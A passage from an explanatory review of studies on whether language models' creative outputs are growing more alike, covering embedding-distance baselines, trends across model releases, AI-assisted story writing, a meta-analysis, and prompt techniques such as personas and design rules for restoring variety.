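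Their second, more serious objection is to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues treated two answers as nearly the same if the distance between them was below 0.2, and found that 61.2% of pairs were that close even with a setting meant to increase variety. They compared this with answers to different requests, which are about 0.89 apart. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, were typically only 0.28 to 0.30 apart, and 20–32% of such pairs fell below 0.2. The models' answers fell below 0.2 two to three times as often, so they are still more alike than answers expressing different ideas, but by much less than it first appeared.

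Nobody has yet shown how varied people's answers to these requests are. The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so models may be reproducing people's habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett's study is therefore better evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, although its tasks are more artificial.

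### Are models growing more alike?

To look for a trend, Patel, Wenger and colleagues sorted their 68 models by release date into nine successive groups and compared models from different companies within each group. Average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on unusual uses, and much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, on 100 requests from Infinity-Chat.

The larger fall may be partly an effect of the method. The team turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into a single vector, and long lists can look alike even if they share no ideas. Suppose any two uses for a brick have a cosine of c, simply because both concern bricks, and a list's vector is the sum of the vectors of its ideas. The distance between two lists of k different ideas is then

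(1 − c) / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.2, two lists of four ideas are 0.50 apart and two lists of six are 0.40 apart. Real sentence models do not simply add vectors, so this is only a rough calculation, but it means slightly longer lists from newer models could produce the whole decline. A shared layout, such as a bold title followed by an explanation, could have a similar effect. Patel and colleagues leave checking response length to future work. Scoring each use separately would be a better test.

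They also collected one answer per model and request. That probably matters little for an average over hundreds of pairs of models, but one answer can't show whether the range of each model's own answers has narrowed. All the distances come from one small embedding model, a program that turns text into vectors. Repeating the measurement with a second one would show whether the trend depends on the choice of embedding model. The earliest groups contain the fewest models but have the most influence on the slope.

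The team repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual models caused the decline. But every repetition used the same requests, embedding model and whole lists, so a fault in any of these would affect all the results.

The ideas from any single model, by contrast, seem to have become more varied. On the student-product task, Terwiesch and colleagues found that the average distance between ideas was 0.585 for the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and about 0.75 for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1. The exception was o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, which scored 0.495 and repeatedly proposed desk organisers. Both trends can hold at once, because each model could produce a wider range of ideas while the ranges of different companies' models increasingly overlap.

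### When people write with a model

Most creative work with AI still involves a person, who can reject or change what the model suggests. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested whether this preserves variety. In the study, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could get one short opening idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers found the stories written with GPT-4's ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

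Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. A writer who takes the model's idea gets a better story, but if all writers do so, readers get a narrower range of stories. No writer has much reason to turn down the help, since doing so alone would barely widen the range.

So far, using AI has made people's work modestly more alike. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* pooled 61 effects from 19 studies and found an increase in similarity of 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical piece made with AI is closer to the others than about 63% of pieces made without it. The effect held up in sensitivity checks, and publication bias did not explain it.

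*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a longer version of the analysis, found a stronger effect when people had to produce ideas within a narrow topic than when they took open divergent-thinking tests. This fits the five datasets above, where the gap was large for business ideas and small for unusual uses. It fits less well with the suggestion that one experiment showed no clear drop because its task was narrow.

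### How far prompts and settings restore variety

The sameness may come from asking every model the same plain question. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several remedies on the student-product task with GPT-4o. Its ideas were 0.679 apart on average, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas.

| What the researchers did | Average distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 | 83% |
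| Asked for new solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 | 64% |
| Added a random design rule, such as "must fold flat" | 0.735 | 60% |
| Had the model draft ideas, then vary them step by step | 0.698 | 20% |
| Added a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt | 0.686 | 7% |
| Told the model twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 | Gap widened |
| Asked for one idea in each new session | 0.452 | Gap widened |

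The last row comes closest to what happens when many people ask the same question. A model can avoid repeating itself within one long list, but not across sessions. The usual comparison of one long list from a model with the ideas of a class of students may therefore understate how alike different users' answers are.

The personas worked because there were many of them. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that telling the model to think like Steve Jobs raised the average distance only from 0.623 to 0.632. Creativity techniques recommended by Harvard Business Review lowered it slightly. Terwiesch and colleagues found that stranger personas, including Martians, did not keep increasing variety either. GPT-4o produced new kinds of ideas, but these again resembled one another. When the team told the model to be bolder, many of the products it proposed had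 a scent.

Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave an average distance of 0.763, which was not significantly below the students' figure. But GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.756 on its own, so most of the gain came from using a model whose ideas were already varied.

A company can also ask the model for far more ideas. For each student idea, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance to the closest of GPT-4o's ideas. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. They describe this as almost reaching human-level coverage, which is generous, since ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only an eighth. The largest of these distances fell even less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

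Simply asking for creativity does less. In Wenger and Kenett's preprint, telling models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising $200 for the top score, raised the distance between different models' answers on the unusual-uses task from 0.459 to 0.576, well short of the 0.738 between people. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any change to the instructions. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but Dolan reports that they soon turned into gibberish.

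*IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models as a group stayed within a shared range of solutions, most of them digital.

Changing the prompt can also vary the wording of the answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on 15 models, and all five increased the variety of the answers as measured by vectors. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

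Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies that run chatbots could add varied instructions without users having to do anything. It is still unclear how much this would reduce the quality of the ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured only the variety of the ideas produced with personas and design rules, and did not ask buyers to rate them. A product for a nursing student on night shifts may differ from the rest because few other students would want it.
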